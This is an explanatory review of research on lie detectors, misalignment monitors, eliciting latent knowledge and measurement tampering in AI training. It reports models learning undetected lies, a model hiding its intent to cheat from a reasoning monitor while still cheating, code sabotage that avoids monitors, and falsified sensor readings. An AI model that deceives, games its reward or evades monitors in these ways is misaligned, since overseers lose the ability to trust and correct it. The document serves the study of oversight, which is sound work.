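They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a lie in response to the same question. A lie was an answer that contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. They used 5% of the examples, with correct labels, to train a probe on the activations of a language model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, and then used the probe to screen the remaining answers. A simulated reviewer then chose between the answers, with odds set by their scores. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the probe detected scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored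 2. The high score for missed lies represented a hurried reviewer who prefers a pleasing falsehood. The simulated reviewer preferred a missed lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time.

By these scores, a detector that catches a third of lies is enough to deter a model that can't tell which lies will be caught, because the average lie then scores 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1, the same as the truth. Deterring the trained models took a far better detector.

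| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. Training can therefore reinforce the lies that score well. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. The deterrence calculation fails because training favours lies the detector misses, so the detector's average catch rate no longer applies.

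DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model only on the fixed pairs of answers, so the model never tries out answers of its own. The model's deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the model learned how often the labels favoured lies but could not learn to tailor a lie to the detector.

A third influence was the penalty that GRPO applies when the model's answers drift from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to roughly 90% undetected lies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a detector that caught 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

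All of these settings left an incentive to deceive, because an undetected lie always scored higher than the truth. Training with an accurate detector still led to honesty, apparently because the labels contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact scores, training generally produced more deception at the same detector accuracy. A more capable learner might therefore need a better detector.

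### Larger models and mismatched detectors

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion, keeping the drift from the reference model equal across sizes. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in training, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The 2025 study had found no clear trend with size. The 2026 models were all tested at the end with one fixed detector setting, which differed from the one used in training, so the 14% can't be compared directly with the 1% of lies that the detector missed in training.

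The worry about capable learners was partly justified. At lower detector accuracies, larger reward models better captured the simulated reviewer's preference for undetected lies. But larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and this outweighed the first effect.

The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged answer instead of sending it to an expert. This worked about as well, with 10 to 20% undetected lies when the detector caught at least 90%, and needed no expert once the detector had been trained.

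The detector did much worse on material unlike its training data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different dataset and set it to catch 90% of lies, it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on other models' answers could flag more than half of the truthful ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that many lie-detecting probes failed on new tests of honesty, while a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which includes Cundy and Gleave's detector, says the probes it compares differ most in the composition of their training data.

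These results may not carry over to the most capable current systems. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and ran few experiments at the largest model size. All the lies contradicted something in the conversation, so a careful reader could have caught them without a probe. Training also relies increasingly on automatically checked tasks, where this method is untested.

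### The case for holding the signal back

A developer with a good misalignment detector can use it in training or save it to test the finished model. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for saving it. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Suppose also that the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but that a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

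If the developer trains on the test, MacDermott expects misaligned models to learn to pass it, which leaves the chance of an aligned model at about 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea, the odds of alignment among models that pass are

(10 × 0.9) : (90 × 0.1) = 9 : 9

or 50%. The second figure follows from the assumptions, while the first is a judgement about how training behaves. MacDermott compares two people who each want to give money to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence without warning. The other puts up a poster with the sentence on it, and people who speak no French look up the translation.

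Retesting doesn't help if every training idea is bad, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass, with a 65% chance of one within ten attempts. Commenters on the post noted that real training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. MacDermott also accepts that a weak test adds little. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%.

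*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sets out both positions and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." It also describes an OpenAI experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning. Josh Levy objected that the monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions, so hiding the intention was easier than solving the problem honestly.

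Bronson Schoen, another researcher quoted there, stresses the need for a detector that isn't used in training. A developer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning and activations. If training on the activations makes bad behaviour disappear, the developer may have no independent way to tell whether the model has improved or its activations have become misleading.

### The case for training on it

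Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers should find out whether using a model's internals in training helps, instead of ruling it out. All training already rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and a model's internals may show things its behaviour can't, such as whether it acted well only because it knew it was in training.

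*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test can also make aligned models more common. By Bayes' rule, the odds of alignment after a pass are

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

In MacDermott's example, training that made the test useless would still be worthwhile if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, because using the test only to screen finished models gives 50%. If training raised the share only to 30%, screening would be better. But screening requires more training runs. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six complete runs on average to get one that does.

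Several experiments suggest that training can raise this share, or at least avoid teaching evasion. Besides the lie-detector results, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic study that trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to plant flaws in code without alerting monitors. One monitor saw only the code and another also saw the reasoning. The model couldn't use its reasoning to do better without alerting the monitor that read it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, training against a deception probe sometimes produced models that evaded it, but heavy enough penalties for deception and for drift from the original model produced honest ones. Kaufmann and colleagues found that training on written reasoning made it less informative when the rewards for the reasoning and for the final answer conflicted. Such a conflict arises when training penalises signs of cheating in the reasoning but still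 rewards answers that cheat.

These experiments show that training on a detector can work, but in each one the researchers could judge success because they had an independent way to identify the bad behaviour. A developer who relies on the detector because no other check exists can't confirm that the conditions under which training worked also hold in their case. This is a reason to keep at least one good signal out of training, even if others are used.

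The reserved signal has to fail in different cases from the signals used in training. Nanda suggests training against a fixed probe and fitting a fresh one afterwards for the audit. Updating the probe throughout training might work better at first, but could produce a model that no probe can read. A fresh probe isn't necessarily independent, though. When Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted their detector to the trained models' own activations, the measured rate of undetected lies hardly changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that training a model to deceive can degrade probes, but that a probe may also fail because its training examples were too narrow. If the reserved probe detects no lies, the developer therefore also needs to test it on known lies from the finished model.

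## Whether the signal can be kept out of the model's reach

All the checks so far work only if the signal is true. Suppose the warehouse system can set the number on the scale's display. It can then file any list and make the display match, so the reading rules out nothing. Random weighings also fail, because the system can wait for the owner to choose a set of crates and then display the sum of their listed weights.

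### The diamond in the vault

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center described an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through a camera. The developers train one model, the *predictor*, to predict what the camera will show after a given series of actions. They then choose actions that should leave the diamond in view.

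Suppose a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in the room. The predictor correctly predicts a picture of a diamond, and it may represent the theft internally, since the theft helps explain the picture. The developers therefore train a second model, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows how a direct translator's answers would differ from those of a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the camera would.

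| What happened | Camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and blocked the camera | Diamond | Yes | No |

If nobody can interfere with the camera, a picture of the diamond rules out an empty vault. But a thief who can put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera can make an empty vault and a full one look the same to it. A sharper camera delivers more bits, but it still can't distinguish the two cases if the screen is sharp enough.

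### Adding sensors and experiments

The developers could install a second, hidden set of sensors and show their readings to the people who label the training examples. Those people would then notice some thefts that the main camera missed. But a human simulator can predict the hidden readings too, and answer as a person who had seen all the readings would. If the model can work out where the hidden sensors are, this is only slightly harder than predicting one camera.

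Another proposal is to install sensors of randomly chosen designs and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The developers could then use the model to predict readings for thousands of sensors they never built. In training, however, every description matched a real sensor, so training doesn't settle what the model will predict when its information shows that the sensor doesn't exist. Even a correct prediction may be useless, because if the thief would have found and altered the extra sensor, the correct prediction is the altered reading.

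The developers could also ask a second AI system to design an experiment that would reveal a problem, such as an X-ray of the room. The results still reach people through sensors, and an experiment can produce false signs of interference. Suppose the developers distrust any room in which a short experiment turns up such a sign. Suppose also that interference lasting 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose, and that faking the signs in an untouched room takes just over 100 steps. The test works for interference that lasted 200 steps, which takes 10 steps to expose. But if the interference lasted 2,100 steps, exposing it takes 200 steps, longer than faking the signs in an untouched room, so the most compromised room looks safer than the untouched one.

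Physical consequences may help distinguish a false reading from a real change. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) defines a *measurement anomaly* as one that replaces only the reading, and a *mechanistic anomaly* as one that changes the quantity itself. Only a mechanistic anomaly can affect other things that depend on the quantity. If 20 tonnes of goods really leave the warehouse, the trucks that later empty it will burn less fuel, but altering only the display won't change how much they burn. The paper treats anomalies as random events, though, and a deceiver could alter the fuel records as well.

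The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show that the proposals could fail, not that they usually would. In an ordinary warehouse, a thief has to falsify one more reading for each instrument added. The redundancy bound still applies, so an instrument adds protection only if the reporter doesn't control it.

### Making interference harder than the task

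Developers may not need sensors that nobody can fool. If a system takes the easiest route to a high score, it will guard the diamond as long as guarding is easier than falsifying every reading.

How strong the sensors must be therefore depends on how hard the task is. Sensors that would take a month of skilled work to fool are strong enough if doing the task honestly takes a week, but not if it takes a year. If the task is impossible, any interference that can succeed is easier than doing the task.

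Adding sensors makes interference harder, most of all when each sensor takes a separate effort to fool. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of five sensors. If the chances are independent, the chance of fooling all five is 1 in 100,000. If all five send their readings through one recorder, and the attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over, the chance is at least 1 in 100.

In one cryptographic proposal, the diamond carries a tag containing a secret key, and a laser sends the tag a constant stream of random challenges. The tag answers each with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the key, and a high-speed camera records the answers. A false picture would therefore also have to contain correct answers to challenges that nobody could predict. If the camera takes 1,000 frames a second, a thief has about a millisecond to move the tag or redirect its signals without leaving a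 gap in the recorded answers.

Supporters of the idea have doubts too. They think such a theft would be extremely hard, but not physically impossible. The weakest point is the link between the tag and the diamond, since a correct answer proves that the tag is in the room but not that the diamond is still attached to it. The tag would need sensors to detect its removal and destroy the key, and someone would have to protect those sensors. It is also unclear how to extend the method to outcomes that have nothing to attach a tag to, such as whether a company's advice to its customers was fair.

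A more basic objection is that hardening doesn't change the system's aims. A system willing to harm people to falsify the readings remains dangerous even while physical barriers stop it.

### What correct feedback can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out what training can achieve when people can't observe the truth directly. In these diagrams, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Some variables describe the environment, and others stand for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

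In the diagram of the vault, an arrow runs from Y, the diamond's presence, to the camera picture, and another runs from the picture to the people who evaluate the agent's answers. No arrow runs directly from Y to the evaluators, so the score can't depend directly on whether the diamond is there.

The main definitions are as follows:

- An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes.
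- An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy for its objective under every change in the environment's probabilities, such as a rise in thefts or a broken sensor.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest answers are always truthful once an agent has enough information and is capable enough. This is a reason to reward true answers as a way to produce honesty, but doing so could instead produce what they call an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluators would consider correct. It generalises the human simulator to any method of evaluation.

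Suppose the developers train an agent on 1,000 cases and give it one point for each answer the evaluators accept. The agent always knows whether the diamond is there.

| Evaluators' mistakes in training | Honest agent's score | Evaluation simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the 20 mistakes in the first row follow a pattern that the agent can learn, honesty no longer earns the highest score. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator.

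Their main result concerns the second row. Suppose the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favour any robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Both get perfect scores in training and differ only in situations that training never covered.

The theorem doesn't give the probability that this will happen, and a particular training method might usually produce honest agents. But it means that perfect feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent. To guarantee one, the developers would need evaluators who are right in every situation the agent might meet, or a way to choose between agents that behave identically, for instance by examining their internals. Friedl and colleagues propose no such method. They also assume that the agent and its developers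 describe the world with the same variables, which may not hold for a very advanced system.

A separate instrument can change which behaviour scores highest. In one example, the wind gauge at a weather station jams and always shows no wind. If the evaluators have only that gauge, the agent scores best by repeating its reading. If they check the agent's answers against another station, a robustly capable agent will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from other evidence.

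### A benchmark for falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's internal activity can reveal that someone has falsified its measurements. It introduces four datasets in which every case has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome.

In a small *trusted set* of simple cases, the measurements always match the truth. The remaining cases include some in which every measurement is positive. These are *real positives* if the outcome is good and *fake positives* if it is bad. The detectors never receive the true outcomes for these harder cases.

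| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Training cases | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in a simulated vault? | Shine, hardness and a printed list of contents | 25,000 | 20% | 8% |
| Stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
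| Function correctness | Is a computer program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% |

A program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first is a fake positive if its only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. In the stories, GPT-4 judged both what an auditor would find and what would really happen.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then used its activations in several ways:

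- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to tell trusted cases from cases whose measurements contradict one another. The hope is that successful interference looks like failed interference inside the model.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from all other positives, in the hope that the fake ones look strangest.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set.
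- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they are.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper says in one place that these results are close to those of a probe trained on the true outcomes, and in another that they fall well short.

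If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 0.93 must reject about a third of the real positives to catch 95% of the fakes. The diamond dataset has four real positives for every fake one, so this would cut the share of fakes among accepted cases from 20% to about 2%. That might be enough for a developer who only wants to avoid rewarding interference, but not for one who must prevent every theft.

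The methods did worse elsewhere. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method on the stories but was far from perfect. It beat the simple baselines on text properties, but no method beat them on function correctness.

Probing for evidence of tampering stopped working in a variant of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find signs of interference. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe learned to predict whether an overseer would find evidence, rather than whether interference had taken place. If so, the detector had the same human simulator problem it was meant to avoid.

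The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they only read examples of interference that the researchers had written or generated. The experiments did not reward the models for avoiding detection. The diamond results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the programming keywords with arbitrary letters, which suggests the model relied mostly on patterns in the dataset rather than its knowledge of code.

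Later work has extended the benchmark but has not settled the problem. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the benchmark's creators, argues that detecting interference should be easier than the general problem of training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a misleading feature matches the truth on every labelled example. Its method learns a set of possible concepts instead of just one, and the paper tries it on the tampering benchmark.

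Other researchers have looked for anything unusual in a model's activity, whatever its cause. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They conclude that the approach may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

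### Testing a sensor with secret inputs

An overseer can also test whether a sensor is still responding to the world. The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed such a test in 2009 for industrial plants, where an attacker might replay old sensor readings while damaging the equipment. In their method, *physical watermarking*, the controller adds small random variations to its commands and checks that the effects appear in the sensor readings.

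The warehouse owner could do the same with a hidden 10-kilogram weight. Each minute, the owner secretly tosses a coin and puts the weight on the scale for heads or takes it off for tails. A live reading follows the tosses. A recording from last week matches each toss with probability 1/2, so it has about a one in a million chance of matching twenty tosses in a row.

The test takes longer with a noisy scale. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 50 kilograms. The owner subtracts the expected average from each reading, reverses the sign for tails, and averages the results. The average should be about 5 kilograms for a live scale and zero for a recording. Its standard error after n minutes is 50/√n kilograms. After 3,600 minutes, or two and a half days, the standard error is 0.83 kilograms, and a threshold of 2.5 kilograms gives the wrong answer about 0.1% of the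 time. Halving the weight would disturb the warehouse less but make the test take four times as long.

Whether the test exposes interference depends on whether the interference breaks the link between the secret input and the reading.

| Interference | Does the test expose it? |
|---|---|
| Replaying an old recording | Yes |
| Freezing the display at one number | Yes |
| Shifting every live reading by a fixed amount | No, because the reading still follows the weight |
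| Inventing readings with knowledge of the coin tosses | No, because the invented readings can include the weight |
| Removing goods from the scale | No, because the sensor is working correctly |

The owner can detect a fixed shift if they also know what the scale should show, for instance by weighing a standard load. Otherwise, the test shows only that the reading is live, not that it is accurate.

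Arms inspectors face a similar problem when they leave a radiation detector in a country that may want to alter it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes changing the detector's settings at random and recording how its measurements change. Inspectors do this once while they trust the detector and again later, then compare the two sets of results. The method detected several representative kinds of tampering.

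Inspectors can use only the settings they tried before the detector left their custody, because after that they can never be sure no one has tampered with it. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, therefore compare the detector with other detectors instead of with its own past behavior. Detectors also respond differently for reasons other than tampering, so a simple threshold may no longer be enough to identify it.

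### Internal activity as a trusted signal

An AI model's internal activity is attractive as a signal because developers can copy it from the computer's memory without asking the model anything. Developers increasingly need such a signal as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system, and reports that several of the properties behind it are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

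凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

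Lindsey (2026) reports similar findings from Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which Lindsey argues makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

Whether activations count as a trusted signal depends on what the overseer wants to know. A complete copy of the activations records everything the model computed, provided that the model can't alter the software that makes the copy. But the activations can show at most what the model represents about the diamond, not whether the diamond is in the vault. If the thief's screen has fooled the model, that representation will be wrong.

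A developer must also interpret the copy to use it, and the interpretation can be wrong even when the recorded numbers are completely trustworthy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one tool for interpreting it, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the concepts it represents. The original lens averages calculations from many positions in a large body of text, and some positions add enough noise to spoil the result. An improved version sorts activations into groups, fits a separate lens to each, and learns to give little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. It identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

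The proposals sent to the Alignment Research Center show how hard it is to guarantee a correct translation. The Center received 197 and gave prizes to 32. One winning idea was to penalise a reporter for changing its answers sharply when the predictor's activity had barely changed. Suppose a thief raises the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera to catch. The direct translator gives similar answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator.

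The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores facts as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so a direct translator of that predictor would also have to change its answers sharply. Nobody has shown that real models store facts this way, but a developer who relies on the penalty has to know that they don't.

Training can also change what activations reveal, particularly if it rewards a model for passing a test of those activations. For now, Lindsey treats readings of internal activity as useful but fallible evidence. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but its researchers don't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Developers can check a translation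 tool on cases where they already know what the model represents, but those are mostly cases that people understand, and the tool matters most in cases they don't understand.
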